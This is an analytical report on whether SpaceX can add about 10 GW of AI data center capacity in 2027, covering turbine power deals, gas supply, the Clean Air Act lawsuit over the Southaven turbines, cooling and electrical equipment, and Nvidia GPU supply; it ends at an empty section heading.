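SpaceX and Musk have gone to several suppliers for generators. In September 2025 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported that xAI accounted for two-thirds of the order book of Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which rents out turbines. Most of that capacity was to belong to a joint venture in which xAI held 49.9%. According to Cleanview, SpaceX's prospectus disclosed a deal to buy mobile turbines for about $2 billion and further turbine purchases worth $925 million. In July 2026 Musk bought APR Energy, which owns a fleet of mobile gas and diesel generators, for $1 billion (ServerNews,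 *Для электроснабжения xAI Илон Маск купил за $1 млрд энергокомпании APR Energy*, 2026). Washenko expected the fleet to power SpaceX's data centers (*Elon Musk bought a gas turbine company*, 2026).

The table estimates the capacity of the last three deals by assuming a price of $1 million to $1.5 million per megawatt.

| Deal | Date | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Solaris, rental and joint venture | 2025 | 1.14 GW |
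| Doosan Enerbility, five large turbines | Late 2025 | 1.9 GW |
| Mobile turbines, about $2 billion | April 2026 | 1.3–2 GW (estimate) |
| Other turbines, $925 million | Early 2026, with purchases through 2029 | 0.6–0.9 GW (estimate) |
| APR Energy, $1 billion | July 2026 | 0.7–1 GW (estimate) |

Together these come to 5.6 to 7 GW. About 1 GW from TVA would bring the total to roughly 7 to 8 GW, close to the "more than 8 GW" that Knuhtsen and colleagues say Musk controls. Some of the deals may overlap, and many of the turbines are already at Memphis and Southaven. SpaceX may have undisclosed orders, but the known ones fall well short of what it needs for 2027.

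New turbines can take a long time to get running. Solaris expected to have all of xAI's turbines running by the second quarter of 2027, nearly two years after it reported the orders. The $925 million of purchases runs through 2029. Doosan's turbines produce 380 MW each, and a plant of that size usually takes years to build. The Southaven permit covers 41 turbines but not Doosan's, which will need their own permit or a different site.

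The big turbine manufacturers, such as GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, have orders booked years ahead, so data center builders have turned to smaller turbines, piston engines, fuel cells and used machines. Buying APR Energy let Musk get generators without waiting for new ones to be built, but any that APR has rented to other customers will become available only when those contracts end.

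SpaceX is also competing with richer companies for the same equipment. Microsoft had signed contracts for over 5 GW of behind-the-meter power when SemiAnalysis (2026) reviewed the market. Google, long reluctant to burn gas at its own sites, is installing 930 MW of turbines at one campus and 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming. SemiAnalysis expects American data centers to have more than 40 GW of on-site power by 2028. SpaceX would need almost a third of that in a single year.

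The temporary turbines leaving Southaven will help. Knuhtsen and colleagues say SpaceX's plan includes moving mobile turbines, and the 69 that were in Southaven in July could run about 1.5 GW of computers at another site if Gaffney's capacity figure is right. But SpaceX can't move them until Colossus 2 has replacements.

New grid connections will probably come too late. The TVA link took at least 18 months from the utility's early studies to the announcement, even though SpaceX agreed to build the power lines and transformers itself. A similar project that started at the end of 2026 would finish in mid-2028. SpaceX is also planning Colossus 3, a 6 GW data center in Cochise County, Arizona, and has offered to pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades there, according to Voltgrid News. Upgrades on that scale are unlikely to deliver much power in 2027.

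### Getting enough gas to each site

Unlike diesel, natural gas is hard to store at a data center, so a pipeline has to deliver it as fast as the turbines burn it. If the turbines turn 36% of the gas's energy into electricity, generating one gigawatt takes about 220 million cubic feet of gas a day. Generating 12 GW would take about 2.6 billion cubic feet a day, somewhat more than one large long-distance pipeline can carry.

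The United States produces more than 100 billion cubic feet of gas a day, so the country as a whole has enough, but getting it to a particular site is difficult. Cleanview notes that Colossus 2 has only a small domestic gas line, which helps explain why its turbines stand at an old power station instead. Many good building sites will have the same problem. A nearby pipeline may have no spare capacity for another large customer, and a new branch needs land rights, permits and construction crews.

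Cold weather is another risk. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, demand for heating soared while several large gas plants failed, and the state's grid came within minutes of a collapse that could have lasted days. SpaceX plans to run its Starbase data center, also in Texas, on gas. Batteries could power such a site for a few hours without fuel, but not through a freeze lasting several days.

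### Starting a building before finding its power

Knuhtsen and colleagues say that SpaceX often finds a site's power only after construction has begun, and they mean this partly as praise. If a building takes four or five months to construct, securing all its electricity first may delay a company by longer than that.

Colossus 2 began this way, since xAI bought the warehouse before it bought the Southaven power station. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues could see neither a substation nor turbines beside the data center in an image from August 2025, but the first cluster was running about two months later. xAI was lucky to find a disused power station about a kilometer away, and Solaris had turbines to rent.

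Repeating this at many sites in 2027 would be much harder. SpaceX would need land, gas and generators for several buildings at once, and the last buildings would get whatever equipment was left. It could save time by moving mobile turbines to whichever building was ready first, but only if it had enough turbines overall. SpaceX would lose about $420 million to $500 million in revenue for each month that a finished 500 MW building had no power, based on Cleanview's estimate of what AI data centers earn.

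SpaceX's nameplate capacity includes GPUs that are switched off, so it might not reflect a shortage of power. SpaceX could report 13 GW at the end of 2027 while some of the racks still had no turbines to power them.

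## Permits, pollution and the neighbours' lawsuits

Colossus 2 started up quickly partly because Mississippi let xAI power it with gas turbines that had no air permits. In October 2026 a federal judge rejected the main legal argument for allowing this. If other courts agree with her, SpaceX will find it harder to power new sites in 2027 with trailer-mounted turbines that don't yet have permits.

### Which permits a gas plant needs

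The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, leaves most permitting to the states. Each state writes a plan for meeting national air quality standards, and once the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it.

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, is suing xAI over the turbines. Its *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets out the rules in Mississippi. Anyone building a new stationary source of regulated pollutants, however small, must first get a construction permit. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons of one such pollutant a year also needs a Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) permit. To get one, the company must show with a computer model that the plant won't push the surrounding air past national standards. It must also install the "best available control technology", which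 for gas turbines generally means a catalytic system that removes about 90% of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust.

xAI went through this process for the permanent plant in Southaven. Its subsidiary MZX Tech, which runs the site, applied in August 2025 and received a PSD permit in March 2026, about six and a half months later. Opponents challenged the permit, and the state's Permit Board upheld it after a hearing on November 9 and 10, Ireland reported. The challenge doesn't seem to have delayed construction, which was already under way in July.

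The data centers themselves need water permits. Mississippi says a SpaceX subsidiary began construction in Southaven without them (Broadband Breakfast, *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges*, 2026). The fines could reach $6.1 million (*SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*, 2026). A 500 MW building would bring in that much in less than half a day, based on Cleanview's estimate of what AI data centers earn.

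### When is a turbine "mobile"?

On July 25, 2025, xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) that it would start with temporary turbines in Southaven. Four days later, MDEQ replied in two paragraphs that the turbines needed no permits. The agency considered each turbine "mobile" because it would stay on a trailer and "temporary" because it would leave within 12 months.

MDEQ didn't limit how many turbines xAI could bring. In May 2026, when the site had 46, the agency said xAI could add more without notifying it, according to *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026). On July 30, MDEQ announced a schedule for retiring all 69 turbines then on the site, most by April 2027 and the last by July 14, 2027. It also let 13 stay beyond the 12-month limit it had set as a condition of the exemption, because the permanent turbines were late.

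The NAACP argues that the exemption never existed. EPA regulations define a mobile source as a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine. A turbine on a trailer can't drive itself, so xAI has to show that the turbine is a nonroad engine, a category that includes small portable generators. But the category excludes any engine covered by EPA's emission standards for new stationary sources. Those standards apply to gas turbines that burn more than 10 million British thermal units (Btu) of fuel an hour, or about 3 MW of heat. A 16.5 MW turbine like xAI's burns roughly 15 times that much. It is also about as long as two semi-trailers end to end, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, and the NAACP says xAI set its turbines on concrete pads.

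The NAACP says that the Clean Air Act has no exemption for temporary major sources. Mississippi's rules provide a permit for plants that stay at a site only briefly, which would be unnecessary if such plants were exempt.

A federal rule change in January 2026 weakened xAI's argument that its turbines were "nonroad engines." When EPA revised its turbine standards, it wrote that it had historically treated even portable turbines as stationary sources. The NAACP called this a rebuke to local leaders in Memphis, who had made the same argument about xAI's turbines there.

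### What changed at the state line

Colossus 2's first buildings are in Memphis, where the Shelby County Health Department issues air permits. The power plant is in Mississippi, so the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) and the state's Permit Board decide on its air permits.

Shelby County's health department in Tennessee also decided in 2025 that temporary turbines of any size were exempt from permits, according to *Wiki/Primary documents*, an anonymous online collection of records. Mississippi therefore wasn't clearly more lenient on temporary turbines. The county did require a permit and the best available pollution controls for 15 turbines that were to stay at Colossus 1.

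The move had more effect on who had a say over the plant. Exhaust from Southaven drifts into Memphis, but people in Memphis can't vote for the Mississippi officials who oversee the plant. The NAACP (2026) complained that the state held its March permit hearing on an election day, nearly three hours from the affected communities. Moving across the state line also put any federal lawsuit over the plant under the Fifth Circuit appeals court instead of the Sixth.

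### The NAACP's lawsuit

The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14, 2026. They want the court to stop the turbines until the companies have permits and pollution controls, and to impose civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In May they asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continues.

xAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the NAACP had no standing to sue, that Mississippi had already classed the turbines as mobile, and that Congress couldn't constitutionally let private groups enforce the Clean Air Act.

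The U.S. Department of Justice sided with xAI in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026). The department argued mainly about who may enforce the law and said little about whether the turbines needed permits. In its view, the executive branch can end a citizens' lawsuit that conflicts with federal policy. It attached a statement from a Pentagon official that US forces had used Grok in striking 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and that limits on its power supply would severely affect military tools.

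On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but found that the Clean Air Act gives it no right to end the case on its own, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Earthjustice is one of the groups representing the NAACP.

On October 30 Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the lawsuit. According to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, she ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts. She accepted that MDEQ had told xAI the turbines were exempt, but said the agency's view didn't bind the court. That view could still reduce any penalties, because judges consider a company's good-faith efforts to comply.

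The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether xAI broke the law, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out. It does remove xAI's best defense in that court. A defendant normally cannot appeal this kind of decision until the final judgment, although a judge can allow it sooner.

### What the plant could emit

Most published emissions figures are for potential emissions, meaning what the turbines could release if they ran at full capacity all year. The NAACP's expert worked from the manufacturers' specifications. MZX Tech's consultants estimated the permanent plant's emissions for its permit application.

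| Turbines | Capacity | Nitrogen oxides, tons a year | Fine particles, tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 temporary | 495 MW | 1,733 | 182 |
| 33 temporary, April 2026 | Not given | 2,508 | 236 |
| Unpermitted plant, October 2026 | Not given | Over 5,000 | Over 400 |
| 41 permanent | 1,240 MW | About 425 | Not given |

The first 27 turbines could emit about 3.5 tons of nitrogen oxides per megawatt each year, roughly ten times as much as the permanent ones, which could emit about 0.34 tons. A catalytic system should reduce emissions by roughly that much. The NAACP says that in April only the 14 smallest of the 33 temporary turbines had suitable controls for smog-forming pollution. xAI said in July that it was investing in new controls for the mobile turbines.

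The NAACP calls the plant by far the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the Memphis area, comparing its potential emissions with the next largest source's reported 743 tons. The 27 turbines would still have ranked first if they had run at half capacity. Their actual emissions are uncertain, partly because xAI had no permit and therefore no permit conditions requiring it to monitor them.

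The evidence of harm to health is less direct, because the NAACP relies on general research about the pollutants and has not shown that illness in Southaven has risen. It is well established that nitrogen oxides help form smog, which triggers asthma attacks, and that fine particles raise the risk of heart and lung disease. In MZX Tech's own model, pollution from even the cleaner permanent plant would exceed "significant impact levels" up to 20 kilometers away. Regulators use those levels to decide which effects need closer study, so exceeding one doesn't mean that the air violates a national standard.

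The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026), which represents the NAACP, cites a study projecting that fine particles from the permanent plant would increase health risks as far away as Germantown and North Memphis. University of Tennessee researchers linked xAI's earlier use of turbines to more air pollution in the Memphis area, according to Particle.news' *Mississippi Regulators Approve xAI’s 41-Turbine Gas Plant for Southaven Data Hubs*.

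### Noise and the offers to buy homes

Three Southaven residents sued xAI, SpaceX and MZX Tech over noise on June 8, 2026, according to the Memphis Flyer (2026). They want to represent more than 10,000 people and accuse the companies of negligence and nuisance (Washington Examiner, *Musk’s xAI and SpaceX sued over ‘inescapable’ noise from data center plant*, 2026). In their complaint, they say squealing, roaring and low rumbling disturb sleep and lower property values, SuperTalk Mississippi reported. xAI denies the claims and says it is spending millions of dollars on sound walls, silencers and quieter turbines. The court has not ruled on the claims.

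In October, real estate agents acting for xAI began offering to buy nearby homes from owners who agreed not to join the lawsuit. The Guardian reported this on October 28, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Offers to Buy Southaven Homes Near Turbine Plant* (2026). In a recording the newspaper heard, an agent said the target was 418 homes and that 18 owners had agreed to sell. County records showed that MZX Tech had bought five since October 9.

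At the local average of about $180,000, all 418 homes would cost $75 million, about 0.2% of the $35 billion to $40 billion that SpaceX expects to spend in the fourth quarter. A letter to residents said only that MZX Tech needed the property "for its business purposes". Knuhtsen and colleagues say the homes would house construction workers, which could be one of those purposes but wouldn't explain the condition about the lawsuit. The purchases would not end the case, because even if all 418 owners sold, they and their families would probably number about a thousand people, a tenth of the proposed class. At least one resident told the Guardian he would refuse to sell because of the condition.

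### The case for the plant

Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, urged the court to "protect these vital state and national interests" and cited $20 billion of xAI investment in the state, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. Mississippi also told the Justice Department that shutting down the turbines would immediately disrupt the state's economy. Claims Journal (2026) attributes the $20 billion to the Southaven plant. But 1.2 GW of turbines would cost less than $2 billion at the prices assumed earlier, so the figure must include data centers and probably their chips.

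An AI data center's cost is a poor measure of its local benefit because most of the money goes to chips made elsewhere. A finished building needs few staff, and although construction brings more jobs, many are temporary. Southaven has gained more directly from the $40 million land swap. Further tax revenue will depend on what exemptions SpaceX receives.

### What the cases could change in 2027

The NAACP needed six and a half months to get past the requests to dismiss its case. Gathering evidence and holding a trial often take another year or more, so a final judgment will probably come after July 2027, when the last temporary turbine is due to leave Southaven.

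A preliminary injunction could come sooner. The court had scheduled a hearing on one for August 24, but in late October Earthjustice said the plant was still operating. The judge would have to weigh the NAACP's chance of winning, which her October ruling improved, against the harm of cutting the data center's power. An injunction early in 2027 could leave many of Colossus 2's computers without power, but by the second half of the year the permanent plant and the grid connection should limit the damage.

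Penalties alone wouldn't stop SpaceX. If the judge counted one violation a day from August 1, 2025 to the end of November 2026, the maximum penalty would be about $61 million, or roughly four days' revenue from a 500 MW building. If she counted each turbine separately, the maximum could exceed $1 billion, which is still a small fraction of what SpaceX plans to spend on data centers.

The larger risk is to new sites. If the mobile turbines SpaceX moves there need PSD permits first, and each permit takes as long as the one in Southaven, SpaceX would have to apply by mid-June 2027 to have permission by the end of the year. At the average emission rate of the first 27 turbines, about 70 MW is enough to exceed the 250-ton threshold for nitrogen oxides. With controls as good as the permanent plant's, SpaceX could install about 700 MW before nitrogen oxides triggered a PSD permit, although other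 pollutants might trigger one sooner.

The Clean Air Act applies in every state, but Brown's ruling doesn't bind other judges. An appeal could affect Starbase, because a Fifth Circuit decision would bind federal courts in Texas as well as Mississippi. That decision wouldn't bind courts in Arizona, where SpaceX is planning Colossus 3. Texas has already approved the first turbines for Starbase, which removes the most obvious ground for a similar lawsuit there. But SpaceX began installing them before it had the permit, so opponents could still seek penalties for the earlier work.

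The federal government is unlikely to enforce the permit rules against SpaceX while it is defending the company in court. That leaves enforcement to the states, which want the investment, and private groups, which usually sue only after the turbines have arrived. SpaceX can therefore probably keep building and deal with legal challenges afterwards, though it can be less sure that a state's approval will protect it. Local politics could also slow it down. Harress reported that voters across the United States overwhelmingly rejected data center projects and initiatives on November 3, and SpaceX needs several more communities to accept a data center.

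## Cooling and electrical equipment

Besides a permitted power plant, SpaceX needs equipment to deliver electricity to its racks at the right voltage and remove the heat they produce. Musk said in October 2026 that power, cooling and related infrastructure now limit AI more than chips do. SpaceX therefore plans to build far more of that infrastructure than its computers need.

### Why the electricity turns into heat

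Nearly all the power a computer draws becomes heat, because the computer doesn't store the energy or turn it into movement. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025) write in *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* that one kilowatt of electricity for computers produces about one kilowatt of heat. Ten gigawatts of new computers would therefore give off about 10 GW of heat at full load.

Nvidia's GB200 rack, with 72 GPUs, draws about 120 kilowatts and gives off as much heat as 80 household space heaters, from a cabinet the size of a large refrigerator. A GB300 rack would give off 144 kilowatts if each GPU accounts for 2 kilowatts. Most racks in the 2010s drew no more than 10 kilowatts, and fans could cool them easily.

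Fans would struggle with the new racks. A common rule of thumb is that each kilowatt of heat needs 165 to 170 cubic feet of air a minute, so a 120-kilowatt rack would need about 20,000. That is enough to replace all the air in a 2,000-square-foot house in under a minute. Water holds far more heat than the same volume of air. If it warms by 10°C on its way through the rack, the flow needed is:

120 kW ÷ (4.2 kJ per kg per °C × 10°C) = 2.9 kg per second

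That is about 45 gallons a minute, which ordinary pipes can carry.

### From the chip to the open air

In a liquid-cooled data center, the heat leaves in five steps:

1. A cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels inside, sits on top of each GPU. Heat passes from the chip into the liquid flowing through the channels.
2. Pumps move the warm liquid out of the rack to a coolant distribution unit. One of these units can typically handle more than a megawatt, or eight GB200 racks.
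3. Inside the unit, a heat exchanger transfers the heat to the building's main water loop. The two liquids flow on opposite sides of thin metal walls and never mix, which keeps dirt out of the cold plates.
4. The building's water flows to a chiller, which works like a very large refrigerator. A fluid called a refrigerant absorbs the heat and evaporates, and a compressor then makes the vapor hot enough to release that heat outdoors.
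5. An air-cooled chiller uses fans to blow the heat into the outside air. A water-cooled chiller passes it to another water loop, which runs to a cooling tower. There some of the water evaporates and takes the heat with it.

The compressor uses the most electricity in this chain. When the weather is cold enough, an operator can bypass it and let the outside air cool the water. The warmer the water can be, the more days of the year this works. If SpaceX can cool its Vera Rubin racks with water at 40°C or more, it could replace many chillers with dry coolers, which are essentially large radiators with fans. It would still need thousands of them, because the largest handle only about 2 MW each.

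### Using water to save electricity

Evaporation removes a lot of heat with little electricity, but the operator has to keep replacing the water. The table compares the two kinds of chiller for a 500 MW building, using typical figures from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. The air-cooled chiller's efficiency is for an outdoor temperature of 35°C (95°F).

| | Air-cooled chillers | Water-cooled chillers and evaporative towers |
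|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the chillers | About 125 MW | About 70 MW, plus tower fans and pumps |
| Water | Very little | About 6 million gallons a day |
| Outdoor units | At least 250 chillers | 60–70 towers |

Across 10 GW, air-cooled chillers would use up to 1.1 GW more electricity on a hot day, the output of about 40 turbines of the average size at Southaven. The chillers alone would add 25% to the computers' load, which could push total demand above the 12 GW that a PUE of 1.2 implies.

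Evaporative cooling for 10 GW would take about 127 million gallons of water a day, and the best cooling method depends on the site. Cooling towers work best in dry places such as Arizona, where SpaceX is planning Colossus 3, but water is scarce there. Starbase is on a humid coast, where evaporation cools less effectively. Air-cooled equipment avoids both problems, and SpaceX can install it without waiting for a large water supply, but it increases the power each site needs.

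### Cooling and water in Memphis

Colossus 1 uses both evaporative cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues identified in aerial images. Inside, cold plates cool some of the equipment, and radiators in the rear doors of the racks remove heat from the air.

In 2024 the local utility expected Colossus to need a million gallons of water a day and 150 MW of electricity at full capacity, according to Michigan Public (2024). That is about one liter per kilowatt-hour, half the typical rate for a site that relies entirely on evaporation. Colossus 1 has since grown to about 300 MW, so it could need 2 million gallons a day if its water use has grown in proportion.

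The site uses drinking water for cooling, according to Hardiman's *Elon Musk gives timeline on water recycling plant*. The city utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, pumps it from the Memphis Sand Aquifer, a deep layer of water-bearing sand. xAI had promised to build a plant that would supply treated sewage instead. A State of Tennessee permit fact sheet (2025) allows for up to 13.5 million gallons a day, shared among three industrial users, including xAI and a TVA gas power station.

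Work on the $80 million Memphis wastewater recycling plant began in September 2025 and stalled in April 2026, according to *SpaceXAI to Resume Work on Memphis Data Center Wastewater Facility* (Oladimeji, 2026). In May, *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms* (Wittenberg and Willson, 2026) reported that nobody would explain why. Musk later wrote on X that the company had to finish Colossus 2 and make it "extremely stable" first. SpaceX has since promised to resume construction by the end of March 2027. It will need a new design team because the original engineers have left the project, according to *xAI commits to restarting Memphis wastewater recycling project in 2027* (Wastewater Digest).

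SpaceX could easily afford the plant, which costs about as much as the company expects to spend every five hours in the fourth quarter of 2026. The delay suggests that SpaceX was short of engineers and managers and assigned the ones it had to projects that add computing capacity.

The pause probably increases withdrawals from the aquifer by more than Colossus 1 uses. Gresham Smith, which designed the plant, expects it to save about 5 billion gallons a year, mostly by supplying other users. At 2 million gallons a day, Colossus 1 would use about 0.7 billion gallons a year.

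Colossus 2 should need much less water per megawatt, at least in its first building, where all 119 chillers that SemiAnalysis counted in August 2025 were air-cooled.

### Between the generator and the rack

A higher voltage lets thinner cables carry the same power with smaller losses, so a data center distributes electricity at thousands of volts and uses transformers near the computers to lower the voltage. If each transformer handles 2.5 MW, a 500 MW building needs about 200, and 10 GW needs about 4,000.

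Switchgear consists of large circuit breakers and their cabinets. It distributes power to parts of the building and cuts off a faulty section before it can damage the rest. Uninterruptible power supplies contain batteries that take over within a fraction of a second if the main supply fails, which gives backup generators time to start.

Each piece of electrical equipment loses a little electricity as heat. These losses typically account for 15–30% of a data center's power overhead. At a PUE of 1.2, that would be 300 to 600 MW for 10 GW of computers.

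Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, and in 2024 and 2025 American buyers commonly waited two years or more for one. If the wait is still that long, a transformer ordered on the day of SpaceX's October call would arrive in late 2028 or later. In that case, SpaceX must either have ordered its largest transformers well before it raised the target or find a way to do without them.

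A data center with on-site generation can avoid the huge transformers needed to connect to a long-distance transmission line. For example, the lines that xAI built from the Southaven turbines to Colossus 2 are medium-voltage, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Such a site still needs thousands of smaller transformers, along with switchgear, and other data center builders are buying the same equipment. The Chinese-made power modules that SpaceX reportedly uses may be a way around that shortage.

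### The plan for 20 GW of power and cooling

Musk's view of what limits AI has changed more than once. In early 2024 he predicted that an electricity shortage would replace the chip shortage the following year, and SemiAnalysis judged him "mostly right" about the physical limits. In August 2026 he told analysts that memory, the chips that hold data for GPUs, was the limiting factor because output was growing by about 20% a year and demand by 200% or more. By October, according to 金融界, he said that power, cooling and infrastructure limited deployment more than chips did.

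The last two statements can both be true if the industry as a whole is short of memory but SpaceX expects Nvidia to give it a large share of the available supply. The October version also suits SpaceX commercially. If the main shortage is of buildings and power, customers will pay more to a company that can provide them quickly.

In August, Musk set a "tentative" target of 20 GW of power and cooling by the end of 2027, but he expected close to 15 GW because he assumed about a quarter of the projects would run late. In October he raised the target, as he did for computing capacity. Cape Fear Advisors reports that the 20 GW is now "incremental", meaning on top of what SpaceX already has, and that Musk called the new target difficult but not impossible.

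The plan leaves a wide margin for delay. The new computers would need about 12 GW, so SpaceX could run all of them with only 60% of the 20 GW finished on time. But spare cooling in Texas can't serve racks in Memphis, so the surplus helps only if SpaceX can send new racks to whichever site is ready. That would require deciding late where each shipment will go.

Musk says he wants a surplus because GPUs cost far more than everything around them. New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* adds that a surplus would let SpaceX install chips as soon as they arrive. To illustrate with invented round numbers, suppose the computers for one gigawatt cost $35 billion and lose their value over five years, while the building, power and cooling cost $15 billion and last 15 years. Leaving the computers idle for a year would waste $7 billion of their value,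 compared with $1 billion for the rest.

If SpaceX finished all 20 GW, it would have 8 GW more than it needed, enough for another 6.7 GW of computers. In the example, that surplus would lose about $6.7 billion of its value in a year, but it would be worth having if it kept just one gigawatt of GPUs from sitting idle for that year. However, SpaceX would also need about $100 billion to build the surplus, on top of the cost of the chips. The reasoning is sound for a modest surplus but much harder to act on at the scale Musk describes.

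### How much of the equipment exists

SpaceX seems to have spare power at Colossus 2. The Southaven plant had about 2.5 GW of turbines in early November, while the computers that Epoch AI believed were running needed about 1.5 GW, including cooling and other overhead. The surplus will shrink when the temporary turbines are removed in 2027.

There is no sign of a similar surplus of cooling. SpaceX has counted more GPUs installed at Colossus 2 than Epoch AI believes are running there. Epoch AI bases its estimates largely on the cooling equipment it can see, so some GPUs may have been waiting for cooling. That would support Musk's view of what holds AI back, but it would also mean that SpaceX had more chips than it could cool, the opposite of its plan.

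The outlook for 2027 is no better. The plan calls for about two gigawatts of power and cooling for every gigawatt of new computers. At that ratio, the 9 GW of data centers that Knuhtsen and colleagues identified would need 18 GW of power, about twice as much as they found under Musk's control.

SpaceX would need about 6,000 more chillers to cool 10 GW of computers, or 16 a day throughout 2027, if each had the same capacity as those at Colossus 2. The full 20 GW plan would take about 10,000, enough for 33 to 37 buildings the size of MiniHard.

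Musk argues that SpaceX can manage this because data centers are a "trivial problem" compared with reusable rockets. In October he said the company might eventually install power and cooling faster than all its competitors combined. It is still far from that, since Google alone probably added at least twice as much data center capacity as SpaceX in the year to June 2026. Good engineers can simplify a design and find substitutes for scarce parts, and Cape Fear Advisors report that SpaceX casts its own turbine blades. But most chillers and transformers come from other companies' factories, where SpaceX has to compete for places in the queue.

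Firm orders would be the best evidence that SpaceX can get the equipment in time. SemiAnalysis warns that developers often announce data centers before they have financing, grid studies or equipment orders. It considers most of the more than 1,000 GW waiting for large grid connections in the United States highly speculative. SpaceX is more credible than those developers because it has built most of what it announced in Memphis. But its known power deals total only about 7 to 8 GW, including turbines it already uses, and it has not published a comparable list of orders for chillers, transformers or switchgear.

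## Whether Nvidia can supply enough chips

To add 10 GW in 2027, SpaceX would need more than three million of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, or about half of what Nvidia is likely to sell to data centers that year. At the monthly pace Musk gave in October, SpaceX would fall well short of the target, even if every GPU were a Vera Rubin.

### What 200,000 GPUs a month adds up to

On October 20 Musk said he expected SpaceX to install about 200,000 GB300s in each remaining month of 2026 and to keep up that pace in 2027, mostly with Vera Rubins, according to 金融界. The expectation was based on SpaceX's progress at the time and was not a promise.

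A GB300 rack draws roughly 135 kilowatts and holds 72 GPUs, so each GPU accounts for about 1.9 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment in the rack. SpaceX's figures for earlier clusters come out slightly higher, at about 2 kilowatts, perhaps because they include network switches outside the racks. At 135 kilowatts per rack, a month's installations draw:

200,000 GPUs ÷ 72 × 135 kW = 375 MW

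Three months at that pace would add about 1.1 GW to the 1.7 GW that SpaceX had at the end of September. The total would be 2.8 GW, which fits Musk's forecast of 2.5 to 3 GW for the end of 2026.

At 200,000 GB300s a month, SpaceX would add 4.5 GW in 2027, less than half of Musk's 10 GW target. It would need about 444,000 a month to reach the target.

Vera Rubin closes part of the gap because each GPU draws more power. Estimates for a full rack are about 190 kilowatts at a lower power setting and 230 kilowatts at a higher one, or 2.6 to 3.2 kilowatts per GPU.

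| System | Added in a year at 200,000 GPUs a month | GPUs a month needed for 10 GW |
|---|---|---|
| GB300, 135 kW per rack | 4.5 GW | 444,000 |
| Vera Rubin, 190 kW per rack | 6.3 GW | 316,000 |
| Vera Rubin, 230 kW per rack | 7.7 GW | 261,000 |

SpaceX would therefore need 3.1 to 3.8 million Vera Rubins in 2027. In August, The Decoder estimated that SpaceX would need more than two million to grow from 1.4 GW to 10 GW using only Vera Rubin. That estimate is compatible with this one, because an 8.6 GW increase would take 2.7 to 3.3 million at 2.6 to 3.2 kilowatts each.

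SpaceX's definition of capacity leaves out cooling, but Musk may have been speaking loosely and counting the power for whole sites. If cooling and other overhead add 20% (a PUE of 1.2), the sums change as follows:

| System | Site power added in a year at 200,000 GPUs a month | GPUs a month needed for 10 GW of site power |
|---|---|---|
| GB300, 135 kW per rack | 5.4 GW | 370,000 |
| Vera Rubin, 190 kW per rack | 7.6 GW | 263,000 |
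| Vera Rubin, 230 kW per rack | 9.2 GW | 217,000 |

Musk's monthly pace comes close to his annual target only in the last row. In that case, SpaceX would report 7.7 GW of new nameplate capacity and end 2027 with a total of about 10.7 GW instead of 13 GW.

Musk may expect the pace to rise during the year. If SpaceX kept installing 200,000 GB300s a month through March 2027, it would add 1.1 GW in the first quarter. Adding the other 8.9 GW in the remaining nine months would take about 310,000 to 375,000 Vera Rubins a month. That is up to almost twice as many GPUs a month as in late 2026, in racks that each need 40–70% more power and cooling.

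### The training cluster planned for June

SpaceX is due to first use Vera Rubin at large scale in the 440,000-unit training cluster that Musk wants to finish by the end of June 2027. He said the cluster would be the most powerful in the world and would greatly help Grok.

Musk's word for the units is ambiguous, since Nvidia builds Vera Rubin from modules that each combine one Vera processor with two Rubin GPUs. But when he gave the size of SpaceX's earlier clusters, he counted individual GPUs. For example, the 110,000 GB200s in the first cluster at Colossus 2 drew about 210 MW, or 1.9 kW each, which is right for one GPU and far too low for a module with two.

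If Musk is counting the same way, the new cluster would fill about 6,100 racks. It would draw almost 0.9 GW at the GB300's 2 kilowatts per GPU, but 1.2 to 1.4 GW at Vera Rubin's rack power. The higher estimate is about the total capacity of SpaceX's data centers at the end of June 2026, and enough to fill about three buildings the size of MiniHard.

The cluster would be 9–11% of 13 GW. That also fits Musk's estimate on the August call that SpaceX would use "maybe 10%" of its computing capacity to train Grok, according to SpaceX's transcript.

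Nvidia would have to deliver most of these GPUs well before June. The first cluster at Colossus 2 took about three months from its first racks to operation, and this one would have four times as many GPUs. If the last racks arrived in April, SpaceX would need an average of 110,000 Vera Rubins a month from the start of the year. That is within the pace Musk described, so supplying this cluster would be much easier than supplying the whole 10 GW.

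Vera Rubin's early sales make the schedule more believable. The new system brought in about $20 billion in its first quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). The largest cloud companies got it running in about a month, half the time its predecessor took, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). Musk's target for the B200, an earlier generation, slipped by three to six months, and a smoother launch reduces the risk of another delay.

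### About half of Nvidia's sales

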